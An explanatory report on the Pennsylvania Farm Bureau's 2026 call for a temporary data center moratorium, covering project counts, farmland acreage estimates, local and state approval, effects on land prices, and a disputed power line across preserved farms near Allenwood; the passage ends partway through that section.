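# The Pennsylvania Farm Bureau's call for a data center moratorium

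## Who is the Pennsylvania Farm Bureau, and what is being built in the state?

The Pennsylvania Farm Bureau is a private membership organization for farmers and the largest general farm organization in the state. It is not a government agency and issues no rules or permits. On September 24, 2026, it published a paper calling for a "temporary, limited moratorium" on large-scale data center development. A moratorium is a fixed-term legal pause on accepting or approving applications for a kind of development. A data center is a building or campus of computers that stores data and runs online services, including artificial intelligence (AI) models. Companies have proposed dozens of large data centers in Pennsylvania, increasingly on farmland.

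### A farm organization built from the counties

Farmers take part in the Pennsylvania Farm Bureau through county Farm Bureaus, a few of which cover two or three counties. County members elect the state board, which in 2026 represents 54 county bureaus in 16 districts, according to the organization's *State Board of Directors* page. Its recruiting page, *Why Everyone Should Become Members*, gives the number of county bureaus as 57. The Pennsylvania Farm Bureau belongs to the American Farm Bureau Federation, along with the Farm Bureaus of the other 49 states and Puerto Rico.

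The Pennsylvania Farm Bureau has about 24,000 members. This figure is approximate because it comes from a Butler Eagle headline, *24k-strong farmers' group seeks data center moratorium amid eminent domain worries* (2026). Eminent domain is the power to take private land, or rights over it, for public use in return for compensation, and utilities can hold it. For comparison, the Altoona Mirror's *Data center developers target farmland* reports that the state agriculture department counts a little over 48,800 farms in Pennsylvania.

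The Pennsylvania Farm Bureau's positions start in the counties, where each county's committee gathers members' ideas, edits them and puts them to the county annual meeting, according to the bureau's *Policy Development* page. Resolutions on local matters become county policy once they pass. Those on state and national matters go to a state committee, which decides by majority vote which to put before the voting delegates at the state annual meeting in November. In 2025 the delegates met on November 16–18 in Hershey, according to the announcement *Mark Your Calendars for PFB's 2025 Annual Meeting*. The process is slow, with one state meeting a year, but a resolution that passes has had support in a county meeting, in the state committee and among delegates from across Pennsylvania.

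Andy Bater, a Pennsylvania Farm Bureau board member, explained the farm organization's interest in computing to the Center for Rural Pennsylvania, a research agency of the state legislature, on July 29, 2026. In the testimony, *The Land Beneath Artificial Intelligence*, Bater (2026) argued that AI is no longer only a digital issue, because it needs land for data centers, transmission lines to power them and water to cool them, and that this makes AI policy a question of land use in rural areas.

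### What a data center is, and what one campus needs

Data centers are not new, and most are small. The environmental group PennFuture, which supports a statewide moratorium, says in *Data Centers* that they range from units the size of a shipping container to "hyperscale" campuses of many buildings on hundreds or even thousands of acres. The market intelligence company Cleanview, in *Data centers in Pennsylvania*, uses "hyperscale" for campuses that serve the biggest cloud and AI firms, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and usually draw hundreds of megawatts (a megawatt is a million watts). The term has no single legal meaning, and each bill or rule sets its own threshold, usually in megawatts or floor area.

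AI has pushed up demand for the largest sites because developers train models on thousands of specialized chips working together, and each use of a finished model takes additional computing. The chips draw a lot of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat. A campus therefore also needs power for cooling equipment, and many designs evaporate water to remove the heat.

Talen Energy developed Amazon's data center campus in Salem Township, Luzerne County, next to its Susquehanna nuclear power plant, and sold it to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. World Nuclear News' *Talen sells carbon-free data centre to Amazon cloud company* puts the potential capacity of the campus's four substations at 960 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Of that, 200 megawatts was associated with a cryptocurrency operation on the site. Talen has since agreed to supply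 Amazon with 1,920 megawatts from the plant, for this campus and possibly others in Pennsylvania, and expects to reach the full volume by 2032, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*. Cleanview lists only 106 megawatts in operation at the campus so far, which already makes it the largest operating data center campus in the state.

Its water use has also grown in steps. In September 2024 the Susquehanna River Basin Commission, an interstate agency that regulates large water users along the river, approved 60,000 gallons a day for the first three buildings. Amazon later asked for a total of 277,000 gallons a day to supply further phases, according to the commission's response to public comments (Susquehanna River Basin Commission, 2026). In March 2026 the commission approved 129,000 gallons a day, the Altoona Mirror (2026) reported. All of these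 figures are for "consumptive use", meaning water that evaporates and does not return to the river. The commission gave the first two figures as 30-day averages and explained that Amazon would not use the full 277,000 gallons every day.

Water use varies too much among data centers to predict the next campus's demand from this one's. According to the Susquehanna River Basin Commission's *Data Centers & Water Use*, demand ranges from under 20,000 gallons a day, the level at which the commission begins to regulate, to millions of gallons, depending on the cooling technology.

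A land dispute in Montour County involves 870 acres of farmland, about 1.4 square miles, for which Talen requested a zoning change. Talen had been paying a premium for farmland around a power station it owns there. The Mon Valley Independent's *Township supervisors across Pa. urge colleagues to adopt zoning for data centers* (2026) quotes Gregory Molter, the county's planning director, on the residents' fears for their water and farmland.

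### How many projects there are

As of November 11, 2026, Cleanview counted 59 data center campuses in Pennsylvania: 43 planned, 3 under construction and 13 operating. Those campuses include 301 buildings, of which 276 are planned, 9 are under construction and 16 are operating. Cleanview has no separate category for approved projects where work hasn't started on site, so the 43 planned campuses can include anything from a first filing to a project with permits in hand.

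Other trackers publish quite different totals. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *New state data center map has critics* (2026) compared several of them in late October, including a map that the state Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) put online in August. *PA DEP's "About 25" Data Centers* (2026), from the trade publication Marcellus Drilling News, later examined the data behind that map and found that far fewer projects had filed for a state environmental permit.

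| Count | Date (2026) | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview | November 11 | 59 campuses | Planned, under construction and operating |
| DEP permit data, in Marcellus Drilling News | November 11 | 27 projects | Only projects that have filed for DEP permits |
| DEP map, in Williamsport Sun-Gazette | October 27 | 73 sites | Data centers and "unconfirmed" data centers |
| A private citizen's tracker, in Williamsport Sun-Gazette | October 27 | 93 projects | 20 withdrawn or rejected |
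| FracTracker Alliance, a nonprofit, in Williamsport Sun-Gazette | October 27 | 112 entries | Sites already in use, and 11 that developers cancelled or suspended |

Pennsylvania's rank among states also depends on whether buildings or campuses are counted. It ranked fourth in the country by number of buildings in October, behind Virginia, Texas and Ohio, but eighth by number of campuses in Cleanview's November list. Pennsylvania's proposals therefore tend to put many buildings on one site.

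Most of the data center capacity planned for Pennsylvania has not been built. The state's ten largest operating campuses have a combined capacity of about 320 megawatts, including 100 megawatts at a cryptocurrency mine. Cleanview tracks eight Pennsylvania campuses with plans for at least 1,000 megawatts each. Building only those eight would raise capacity about twenty-five-fold, but it is unclear how many of them developers will build. The Susquehanna River Basin Commission, whose basin covers about half of Pennsylvania, noted under the heading "More Speculation than Development" that it had issued only one permit for a hyperscale data center by early 2026.

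Data center plans in Pennsylvania are certainly multiplying. One public database listed around 20 proposals in the state when it opened in August 2025 and more than 50 in June 2026, according to Delco Today (2026). Cleanview's count of buildings rose from 261 to 301 in the two weeks to November 11. Better record-keeping may explain some of that growth, but hardly all of it.

### Why developers come

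PennFuture lists the state's advantages for data centers as comparatively cheap land, a robust power grid, abundant water, a low risk of natural disasters and large populations nearby. Pennsylvania also produces more natural gas than any state except Texas, which matters to developers who do not want to depend wholly on the grid. Marcellus Drilling News found that seven of the 27 projects with DEP filings will burn gas on site or have dedicated gas-fired plants.

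The state government has also tried to attract data centers. It exempts their equipment from sales tax, a subsidy that the blog PA Environment Daily (2025) values at hundreds of millions of dollars. In November 2024, Governor Josh Shapiro created a program to speed up permits for selected projects, and data centers came to make up more than half of those accepted, according to *Shapiro's pivot* (Malone, 2026). In June 2025, Shapiro promoted Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on data center campuses in Pennsylvania. The next month, data center developers and related industries announced over $90 billion of potential investment in the state. But on August 18, 2026, Shapiro issued an executive order that removed data centers from the permit program and set new conditions for developers. Most of the proposals now on the trackers predate the order.

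Farmland suits these projects because it is often flat, already cleared and for sale in large parcels. Some of it is also close to transmission lines and fiber-optic cable. A developer who buys a few adjoining farms avoids the demolition and the many small purchases that a site in a town would require.

Some farmland can't be used for data centers because its owner has sold or given away the right to develop it, under a permanent agricultural conservation easement. The owner of a preserved farm can still work the land or sell it, but the easement binds every later owner. Pennsylvania voters approved the state's preservation program in 1988, and by May 2026 it had protected 6,704 farms and 665,585 acres in 58 counties, the Altoona Mirror reported. The agriculture department says that is the most preserved farms of any state. State, county and local governments have spent more than $1.84 billion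 on the program, or close to $2,800 an acre. The average preserved farm is about 100 acres, so Talen's request in Montour County covered as much land as nearly nine of them. It is less clear whether an easement also keeps out a power line that serves a data center elsewhere.

### Who decides on a project

More than one body has a say in approving a data center. The township or borough usually has the first and most visible say, because local governments in Pennsylvania control land use. A state law, the Municipalities Planning Code, gives them this power and limits what they may refuse. A municipality can adopt an ordinance that sets where data centers may go and imposes conditions on noise, height or water. Its elected supervisors or council members then apply those rules to developers' plans. By November 15, 2026, 416 of the state's 2,568 municipalities had adopted a data center ordinance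 and another 529 had proposed one, according to the Pennsylvania Data Center Ordinance Tracker. More than half, 1,343, had done neither.

A **county** has a planning commission that reviews development, and the county's zoning rules can apply where a municipality has none. According to the tracker, county data center rules are in force in 254 municipalities. About five members of the public used to attend the Montour County planning commission's meetings. More than 300 came in February 2026, when the commission voted to deny the change Talen wanted.

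State agencies review particular effects of a project, not whether it belongs on the site. The Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) issues environmental permits, including the air-quality approvals that data centers commonly need for their backup generators. DEP scheduled a public meeting in July 2026 and a 30-day comment period on its proposed air approval for an Amazon campus in Falls Township, Bucks County. Interstate river basin commissions rule separately on large uses of water.

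**PJM** operates the power grid and the wholesale electricity market across all or parts of 13 states (Nuclear News, *Talen and Amazon expand their partnership for Pennsylvania*, 2025). It also plans the new transmission needed to meet rising demand. The **Public Utility Commission**, the state agency that regulates utilities, decides whether a utility may build a high-voltage line in Pennsylvania and along what route. Neither body votes on the data center itself. Township supervisors vote only on what happens inside their township, but the line that supplies a data center there may cross farms several counties away.

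## What does the Farm Bureau ask for, and how did it come to ask?

The Pennsylvania Farm Bureau argued for a "temporary, limited moratorium" on data centers in a 23-page paper on September 24, according to a reply Marcellus Drilling News published the next day, *PA Farm Bureau Wants a Data Center Pause. We Respectfully Dissent* (2026). The pause is meant for studying how data centers affect farmland and rural communities, according to Partsch's *Pennsylvania Farm Bureau calls for data center moratorium* (2026).

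A search found neither the paper nor the Farm Bureau's announcement of it, so the terms given here come only from press accounts. It is unclear from those accounts how long the pause would last, what size of project it would cover, which projects would be exempt, who would impose it, or what would have to happen before it ended.

### What "temporary" and "limited" leave open

A temporary moratorium could end on a fixed date, or it could last until a study is complete or a law is in force. With a fixed date, approvals would resume even if the studies were unfinished or no new rules had passed. An open-ended pause could last for years if an agency is slow or the legislature is divided, so developers and farmers who hope to sell land would probably find it much harder to plan around.

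"Limited" is even vaguer. It could refer to the projects' size, the kind of land they would use, or how far along they are. The last may matter most, because some planned campuses may already have permits or pending applications, and a pause on new applications alone could let them go ahead. A pause that also stopped pending applications would reach much further, and would probably meet more resistance from developers who had already spent money on their plans.

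Much of the Farm Bureau's campaigning in the summer of 2026 concerned a proposed transmission line, but a moratorium on approving data centers would not necessarily stop a utility from planning one.

Food & Water Watch's *PA Sen. Muth Introduces Comprehensive Bipartisan Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes Senate Bill 1359, which would pause the siting and permitting of hyperscale data centers for three years. The bill was already before the legislature when the Farm Bureau published its paper. The Farm Bureau's request may differ from the bill in length, scope or both, so the terms of other proposals are not a safe guide to its own.

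### The position before the summer of 2026

The Farm Bureau's delegates adopted its first data center policy in November 2025. For at least the next eight months, its public statements were mostly about where data centers should go and who should pay for them.

In late May 2026, the York Daily Record asked for reactions to a Republican lawmaker's plan to discourage sales of farmland to data center developers. The newspaper reported in *PA GOP proposal targets farmland sales to data center developers* that the Farm Bureau "opposes the building of data centers on prime farmland". This position does not rule out data centers on poorer soil or old industrial land. The lawmaker took a similar view, saying the state needs data centers and that there are appropriate places for them.

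The dispute became more pressing for the Farm Bureau in June, when farmers in Union and Lycoming Counties learned that a power line for a data center at Allenwood might cross their land. Andy Bater, the state board member for Centre, Clinton and Lycoming Counties, visited them within days. In July, the Farm Bureau held a press conference on one of the farms, where six farmers spoke against the line, according to Columbia Gorge News. Bater used the event to promote a bill on compensation for land taken by eminent domain.

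The Farm Bureau also changed presidents in July. Chris Hoffman resigned after nearly four years in office, following board concerns over staff turnover and an internal review, according to Farm and Dairy's *Pennsylvania Farm Bureau president resigns* (2026). The reported reasons did not involve data centers. Tommy Nagle, an Angus cattle farmer from Cambria County, took over until the next annual meeting, when the organization was due to fill the office, according to The Bradford Era's *Nagle named Pennsylvania Farm Bureau president* (2026).

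### The July 29 hearing

On July 29, the Center for Rural Pennsylvania held a hearing on data centers. Its *Public Hearing on Supporting Local Decision-Making for Data Center Development* lists among the witnesses the manager of Salem Township, where Amazon has its campus, and the administrator of Mecklenburg County, Virginia. The agriculture panel included Emily O'Brien, a government affairs associate at the Farm Bureau, and two of its farmer members, Bater and Barron Shaw.

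O'Brien's written testimony is the fullest account of what the Farm Bureau wanted at that point, and O'Brien did not ask for a moratorium in it. O'Brien recommended that developers choose former industrial sites first and avoid Class I–III soils, the best three of the eight classes the US Department of Agriculture uses to rank land by its suitability for crops. O'Brien also recommended that developers pay for the infrastructure their projects need and get no special tax incentives, and that the state track the effects of what they build.

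The tax request conflicts with the state's sales tax exemption for data center equipment. The other recommendations would mostly affect where a project is built and how much it costs. A developer could in principle meet all of them and start building without delay.

However, the rules O'Brien proposed would take time to write, and developers could file many applications in the meantime. Tracking would take even longer, because it can only measure effects once a data center is running. Someone who wanted the July recommendations in force before the next wave of approvals would therefore have a reason to support a pause. This plausibly connects the July testimony to the September paper, but it is an inference, and the Farm Bureau may have had other reasons.

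Bater submitted separate testimony and went a little further. He wrote in a parenthesis that readers would be correct to infer that he "considers discussion of data center moratoriums worthwhile", but he did not go as far as asking for one. He also distanced himself from opposition to AI itself. He had spent three years teaching farmers about it, used it daily and thought the US had to remain competitive in it.

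Bater's interest in a pause came from local history. In 1942, the federal government used eminent domain to clear Alvira, a farming community near Allenwood, for a munitions plant. The plant ran only briefly and stopped production well before the war ended, but the community never got its land back. Much of it later became federal prison property or state game lands. Bater worried that developers were now building too much, too quickly and in the wrong places, before anyone understood the long-term need, and that some of the same families would suffer for it again.

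The comparison with Alvira is imperfect because the government took Alvira for its own wartime use, whereas data centers are private projects whose developers usually buy the sites from willing sellers. It also isn't evidence of whether demand for computing will last. But it does illustrate why timing matters to farmers. Although a mistaken forecast of demand can be corrected within a few years, a farm lost because of it usually can't be restored.

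Bater did not object to every taking of farmland. He had spent five years helping families in the path of a planned highway in Centre County, and he accepted that the need there was "more apparent". The state had recorded 144 crashes on the existing road over five years, three of them fatal. He had seen no comparable evidence of need for the data centers. He objected to the compensation in both cases because, in his view, the law pays farmers for their land but largely ignores the business they have built on it.

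The Farm Bureau's witnesses seem to have objected more broadly in person than O'Brien did in writing. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette (2026) reports that they disagreed with using farmland for data centers or their transmission lines, and its description of their objection does not mention soil classes. The reporter may simply have condensed what they said.

### When the moratorium request appeared

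The first sign of the new position came on August 13, six weeks before the paper came out, when the Butler Eagle reported in a headline that the Farm Bureau was seeking a moratorium "amid eminent domain worries".

The Farm Bureau may have asked for a moratorium slightly before the August 13 headline. The story, from the news service The Center Square, describes Bater holding up a map of the Gregg Township area while testifying to a state board on a Wednesday. That could have been July 29 or August 12, but July 29 seems more likely because Bater is known to have testified then and newspapers often run wire stories late. If so, the Farm Bureau may have raised a moratorium at that hearing or in interviews around it, even though O'Brien's written testimony didn't mention one.

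The Farm Bureau asked for more than a moratorium that August. At a seminar held by the Clarion-Venango Farm Bureau, O'Brien spoke about Senate Bill 225, which would require compensation for lost business or farm goodwill when property is taken by eminent domain. A short account of the seminar from WPXZ 104.1 FM mentions local concern about data centers on farmland but no moratorium. Bater had worked on the bill with its sponsor, Senator Cris Dush, and reported in July that it had passed the Senate unanimously and was ready for a House vote. The bill would raise what farmers receive for land they are forced to give up, but it would not delay data centers as a moratorium would.

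### Who adopted it

It is unclear who in the Farm Bureau adopted the moratorium position, or when. The delegates probably did not vote on it before the paper came out. The August headline and the September paper both fall between annual meetings, and if the delegates had approved a moratorium as early as November 2025, O'Brien would probably have mentioned it in her testimony the following July. More likely, the board or the staff adopted the position during the summer, perhaps as a way to carry out policy the delegates had already passed.

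A position taken between annual meetings may be just as popular as a resolution that delegates have passed, but delegates have not voted on it. The size of the Farm Bureau's membership therefore doesn't show how much support a moratorium has.

The delegates had their first regular chance to settle the matter at the 76th annual meeting in Hershey on November 17, 2026. They elected four new members to the state board, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Pa. Farm Bureau elects four new members to statewide board* (2026). A search in early December found no report of a vote on the moratorium, so it is unclear whether the delegates endorsed, changed or dropped the request, or never took it up.

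## How much farmland do data centers threaten?

Pennsylvania's proposed data centers would take up at most about 1% of the state's farmland, even if developers built all of them on farms. A few townships would lose a much larger share, probably permanently. There is little evidence on whether data centers also make the remaining farmland more expensive.

### Which land counts as productive

The Department of Agriculture sorts land into eight capability classes by how hard it is to grow ordinary field crops there without damaging the soil. Class I soils have few limitations and Class II soils have moderate ones. Class III soils have severe limitations, which reduce the choice of crops or require measures such as drainage or contour strips. Farmers can plow Class IV soils only with very careful management. Classes V to VII mostly suit pasture or woodland, and Class VIII, which includes bare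 rock, supports no commercial crops. Class III land can still be good farmland, and in a hilly state like Pennsylvania, slope alone puts many productive fields in that class.

"Prime farmland" is a separate federal label for undeveloped land with the best combination of soil, slope, moisture and growing season for crops. In Pennsylvania, most of it is in Classes I and II, while much Class III land is in a lower federal category, "farmland of statewide importance". The Farmland Protection Policy Act requires federal agencies to consider the loss of both kinds, but it does not stop a private company from building on its own land.

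The Farm Bureau has used both standards, and its July request to avoid Classes I–III would protect more land than its earlier opposition to building on "prime farmland". Pennsylvania's Municipalities Planning Code adds to the confusion by calling farmland in Classes I–III "prime agricultural land". PennDOT's *Agricultural Resources Technical Memorandum*, a road planning document, maps "prime agricultural land" separately from the soils that the federal act covers. A law to keep data centers off the best land, such as Representative Marla Brown's bill (Food Tank, 2026), would have to specify which definition it uses.

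Farms cover about 7.1 million acres, or a quarter of Pennsylvania. A search found no current statewide figure for the share of the state or its farmland that is in Classes I–III or federally prime. The closest substitute is a Penn State finding that about 64% of the state's agricultural land was used for crops in 2017. This is only a rough guide to soil quality, because farmers keep some good soil in pasture and woods and plant crops on some poor soil.

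### Farmland was disappearing before data centers came

Pennsylvania lost roughly 220,000 acres of farmland and 8% of its farms between 2017 and 2022, according to the agricultural census figures in BUCKSCO Today's *Pennsylvania Lawmakers Push to Ban Data Centers on Farmland*. The lost acreage was about 3% of the state's farmland, or 44,000 acres a year. The number of farms fell faster than the acreage, so the average farm grew, probably because neighbors took over some of the land.

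Data centers can explain very little of this, since most of the current proposals came well after 2022. The loss was also faster between 2012 and 2017, when farmland fell by 6%, according to Penn State. That works out to more than 400,000 acres.

The census does not record what happened to the land that left farming. Some of it went to houses, warehouses and roads, and Penn State's researchers pointed to population growth in the state's best farming regions. But some of it may have gone idle or grown back into woods. The census also stops counting a place as a farm if it no longer produces enough to sell, so not all of the 220,000 acres was developed.

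Developers had already planned homes or warehouses on several of the proposed data center sites. The land for PAX-1, a planned hub of up to 16 data centers in Middlesex Township, Cumberland County, had been meant for 1,400 homes, according to *Data center developers want to build in three Pa. communities* (Hall, 2026). The Keystone reported that a York County farmer considering a data center told his neighbors that his land had come with a plan for 540 homes when he bought it 17 years earlier. Amazon is evaluating a site where another company had intended to build 3.75 million square feet of warehouses, according to Blackridge Research's *Pennsylvania Data Center Plans Face Delays*.

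This suggests that some of the land would have left farming anyway, but development plans don't always end farming. The York County land was still growing corn, wheat and soybeans 17 years after the housing plan. In Muncy Township, Lycoming County, a hospital bought 100 acres in the 1990s for a senior living facility that it never built, and the site is still cornfields. A data center developer with enough money could end farming on land where earlier plans had failed.

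### Adding up the acres

The table lists ten Pennsylvania sites with published acreages. Hall gives the acreages for the Salem, Middlesex and Muncy sites, and Spotlight PA (2025) gives the acreage for the Hazle Township site. The Carbon County figure is from Blackridge Research, and the Ransom Township figure is from Baxtel's *Data Center News*. The figures for the smaller sites are from Oladimeji's *Plans Emerge for $1.7bn Data Center in Lebanon County* (2026), Spotlight PA (2026) and The Keystone's report on Springdale.

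| Site | Acres | Earlier use of the land |
|---|---|---|
| Packer and Banks townships, Carbon County | 1,400 | Not stated |
| Hazle Township, Luzerne County | 1,280 | Not stated |
| Amazon campus, Salem Township, Luzerne County | 1,200 | Not stated; next to a nuclear plant |
| Ransom Township, Lackawanna County | 930 | Not stated |
| Talen request, Montour County | 870 | Farmland; the county denied the rezoning |
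| PAX-1, Middlesex Township, Cumberland County | 700 | Farmland |
| Muncy Township, Lycoming County | 100 | Cornfields, zoned industrial |
| South Annville Township, Lebanon County | 100 | Not stated |
| A township at the edge of the Poconos | 91 | Not stated |
| Springdale, Allegheny County | 47 | Former coal plant site |
| **Total** | **6,718** | **At least 1,670 acres of farmland** |

The 1,670 acres of confirmed farmland equal about 4% of one year's loss at the 2017–2022 rate and 0.02% of the state's farmland. If every site except Springdale were farmland, the total would be about 15% of one year's loss and 0.1% of the state's farmland. None of these accounts gives soil classes, so it is unclear how much of the land is in Classes I–III. The York County farmer said his site was not prime farmland and was hard to break even on. He had an interest in saying so, but anyone can check such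 a claim against the federal soil survey.

The ten sites in the table are a small part of what developers have proposed. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Tell us about a Data Center Proposal in your Community* said in August 2026 that the state knew of at least 100 proposals. The sites in the table average about 670 acres, so 100 sites of that size would need about 67,000 acres. That is a year and a half of farmland loss at the recent rate, or just under 1% of the state's farmland. If construction took ten years, data centers would take about 6,700 acres a year, adding about 15% to the present rate of loss.

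This is probably a large overestimate. Big projects get more attention, so the average proposal is likely smaller than those in the table. Many proposals are also not on farmland, and the state said the vast majority of developers had not taken meaningful steps toward building.

The total can also be estimated from electricity demand. PAX-1 would use 1.3 gigawatts on 700 acres, or a little over half an acre per megawatt. Amazon's 960-megawatt Salem Township campus has about one and a quarter acres per megawatt. PPL, a utility that serves much of central and eastern Pennsylvania, had 31.8 gigawatts of data center projects at an advanced stage in the second quarter of 2026, according to Baxtel. Building all of them at those densities would take between 17,000 and 40,000 acres. This estimate leaves out the rest of the state, but even the higher figure is less than one year's farmland loss.

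### What the total leaves out

The acreages cover the data center sites, but not all the substations, power lines, gas plants and water works that serve them. This infrastructure can disrupt more farmland than it occupies. Drovers' *Land Rush* describes a grower in Caroline County, Virginia, who is fighting the county's attempt to take 11 acres for a water intake plant. About a third of the water would cool a data center. Losing that land would make it harder to irrigate and manage the rest of a 143-acre field, which has the farm's highest-yielding soils.

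Buildings cover only a small part of most data center sites. The five in South Annville would have about 640,000 square feet of floor space, or 15 acres, on a 100-acre site. But farmers are unlikely to get much use out of the other 85 acres, because a campus also needs roads, electrical equipment, stormwater basins and setbacks from its neighbors.

The projects are also geographically concentrated, which a statewide percentage doesn't show. About 24 of the nearly 70 proposals on one citizen-run tracker in August 2026 were in the Poconos, according to Spotlight PA. Much of that region is forest, so those projects threaten less farmland than their number suggests. In Archbald, a borough in the nearby Lackawanna Valley, proposed data centers would cover 14% of the land, according to Good Good Good's *Proposed data centers would cover 14% of this Pennsylvania town*.

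Talen's rezoning request covered only about 0.01% of Pennsylvania's farmland, but about 1% of all the land in Montour County, the smallest county in the state. Larry Blosky, a member of the county planning commission, told Hall that the biggest factor for him was how rezoning so much farmland at once would affect the landscape. He also said other developers were believed to be buying land nearby. Another resident said landowners around the power plant had received letters of intent to buy their property.

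### Could data centers make other farmland more expensive?

Data centers could also hurt farmers who never sell land to developers. According to the Altoona Mirror, the American Farm Bureau Federation's explanation begins with the prices developers pay. In Luzerne County, 96 families sold 1,700 acres to data center developers for $586 million, or about $345,000 an acre, according to Drovers. One couple received $22 million for an 89-acre hog farm. In Cumberland County, developers offered Mervin Raudabaugh $15 million for 261 acres, or about $57,000 an acre. He turned them down and took about $2 million from the Lancaster Farmland Trust to preserve the farm.

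Few farmers could repay such prices by growing crops, and public preservation programs can't match them either. The Shapiro administration has spent nearly $164 million to preserve 46,178 acres, or about $3,600 an acre. The state pays less than the full price of the land because it buys only the development rights. But an owner who has a developer's offer gives up far more by preserving the farm than an owner who doesn't.

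**Land prices and rents.** After one farm sells for a high price, neighboring owners may hope for a similar offer and refuse to sell for what a farmer can pay. Farmers who want to start out or expand then struggle to buy land. The American Farm Bureau Federation expects rents to rise as well, but this is less certain. Rent depends mainly on what a tenant can earn from the land, and an owner waiting for a developer may be happy to rent it out cheaply in the meantime. Rents are more likely to rise if farmers who have lost leased fields to a data center bid for the remaining fields. Tenants may also get shorter leases, which would make it risky to spend money on drainage, fences or soil improvement.

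**Reinvestment.** Section 1031 of the federal tax code lets someone who sells business or investment land postpone the capital gains tax by buying other real estate. The seller has 45 days to identify the new property and 180 days to complete the purchase. A farmer who sells to a data center developer therefore has a strong reason to spend the money quickly. At $15,000 an acre, for example, the $15 million that Raudabaugh refused would buy 1,000 acres, nearly four times the original farm. Other farmers would have to bid against the seller for that land, possibly in counties with no data centers. However, Section 1031 does not require the seller to buy farmland or to stay in Pennsylvania, so the money could be spread over a wide area or go into apartment buildings instead.

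This reinvestment would mostly change who can afford farmland, not how much of it there is, since the land the seller buys can stay in production. Owners who want to sell or borrow against their land would gain, while tenants and new farmers would lose.

**The breakup of farming districts.** Farms depend on feed mills, equipment dealers, veterinarians and milk haulers, which need enough nearby customers to stay in business. As farms close, those that remain may have to travel farther and pay more for these services. Farmers may also have to move machinery between scattered fields, and they can come into conflict with neighbors who don't farm. A data center might cause fewer of these conflicts than a housing development because it brings no new households. PAX-1's developer similarly argues that the project would not add to traffic or school enrollment. However, a data center may need several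 hundred megawatts of new power supply, which a housing development is unlikely to need.

A search found no study of how data centers affect farmland prices or rents in Pennsylvania, or in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. The prices developers paid show that the first step occurs, but they do not show whether prices or rents changed on other land nearby. To find out, researchers would have to compare sales and rents near announced projects with those of similar farmland farther away, before and after the announcement. Penn State, which has set up a research network on data centers, lists land use pressure among the open questions and notes that local officials often make decisions without science-based information.

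The other evidence is anecdotal. Karen Dalton, a Republican candidate for Congress in the district that includes Middlesex Township, said farmers had complained to her about trouble acquiring land, according to Farm Policy News' *Farmers Increasingly Rejecting Data Center Bids For Land*. Jeff Tkach, head of the Rodale Institute, a Pennsylvania organization that promotes organic farming, told Food Tank that beginning farmers were struggling to find farmland. Farmland was hard for beginners to find before the data center proposals, and neither account separates the effect of data centers from that of housing, warehouses or interest rates.

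### Could former industrial sites take the projects instead?

Some of the largest projects already use former industrial sites. The owners of the Homer City coal plant, in western Pennsylvania, plan to spend $10 billion to replace it with a 4.5-gigawatt gas plant that would power data centers, according to Axios' *Pennsylvania carves out space in data center race* (2025). TECfusions plans a 3-gigawatt campus at a former aluminum-industry research center in Upper Burrell. If those two sites took 7.5 gigawatts of data centers that would otherwise go on farms, they would spare about 4,000 acres at PAX-1's density.

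Old industrial sites make up a larger share of the projects under construction than of those proposed. Cleanview lists three campuses where work has started: Amazon's in Salem Township, Amazon's in Bucks County and one in Lancaster. The Bucks County campus is on a former steelworks site, and the Lancaster County Planning Department's *A Planning Guide Pertaining to Data Centers in Lancaster County, PA* describes the Lancaster project as the reuse of two former industrial sites. But the list omits PAX-1, where Hall reported in August that early construction was under way on former farmland.

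These sites can appeal to developers because an old power plant or steel mill may still have a heavy-duty grid connection, a water supply and suitable zoning. Penn State cites a plan to reuse an abandoned Pittsburgh steel mill for this reason, and its researchers have studied using abandoned mine land to cool data centers. But a developer may have to clean up contamination, demolish buildings or deal with unstable ground over old mines. Many sites are also too small for the largest campuses. Springdale, for example, has 47 acres, compared with 700 for PAX-1.

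It is unclear how much of the demand such sites could meet, because a search found no statewide estimate of their capacity in megawatts. The 7.5 gigawatts planned at Homer City and Upper Burrell is less than a quarter of PPL's advanced-stage projects, and PPL serves neither place. Data centers planned for industrial sites can also take a long time to start operating. Cleanview listed only 17 megawatts in operation at Upper Burrell in November 2026.

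Reusing a site does not resolve other objections to a data center. In Springdale, residents worried about noise and pollution from a data center on a former coal plant site, according to Axios' *Pa. data center development powering through rising concerns* (2025). The site's owners promised to do better than industrial noise standards require and predicted more than $2 million a year in new tax revenue.

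The 100 acres of cornfields in Muncy Township are zoned industrial, so a rule that steered data centers to "industrial land" would allow them there. To protect those fields, the rule would have to favor land that industry has already used.

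## Can a data center's power line cross a preserved farm?

Yes, a utility can build a power line across a preserved farm, and if the farmer won't sell it the right, it can take that right by eminent domain. It needs approval from the Public Utility Commission, but not from the agencies that paid to preserve the farm. The Farm Bureau took up this problem in June 2026 because the utility PPL had proposed a line near Allenwood, in Union County. PPL has since moved its preferred route off preserved land, but the law has not changed.

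### The Allenwood line

PNK Group, a New York City developer, owns land at Great Stream Commons, a business park in Gregg Township. It has committed to five buildings there, four of which could become data centers, according to Columbia Gorge News. PPL would supply the site through a new 230,000-volt line from Elimsport, in neighboring Washington Township.

In June, PPL presented five possible routes of up to nine miles. Its officials conceded that all five would cross private land, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *PPL transmission project draws residents’ questions* (2026). Bater testified that almost all the farms the line might affect were preserved.

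Terry Snoddy hosted the Farm Bureau's July press conference on the 93-acre preserved farm that his grandparents bought a century ago. He estimated that the routes put about 600 acres of preserved farmland at risk in Gregg Township, and possibly more than 1,000 acres counting Washington Township. A line would occupy much less land. A right-of-way 150 feet wide and nine miles long covers about 164 acres, and farmers could still work much of it. Snoddy expected to lose about five acres of production.

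The farmers said PPL had a better option. Snoddy pointed to two existing rights-of-way that run partway to Allenwood, mostly across state game lands and federal prison property. Brad Sunaday, another farmer, said a former Public Utility Commission lawyer had advised his family that two of the proposed routes could legally cross that public land instead of farms.

PPL does reuse corridors elsewhere. Its *Sugarloaf Project Open House Boards* (2025) describe a 500,000-volt line along an existing right-of-way that PPL is widening. But a utility generally needs the government's consent to cross public land, while it can condemn a private farm over the owner's objection, which can make farmland the easier choice even when public land is nearby. Crossing public land can also draw opposition. *Protect our state game lands* (2026), a Williamsport Sun-Gazette opinion piece, objected that several of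 the June routes appeared to cross game lands held in trust for the public.

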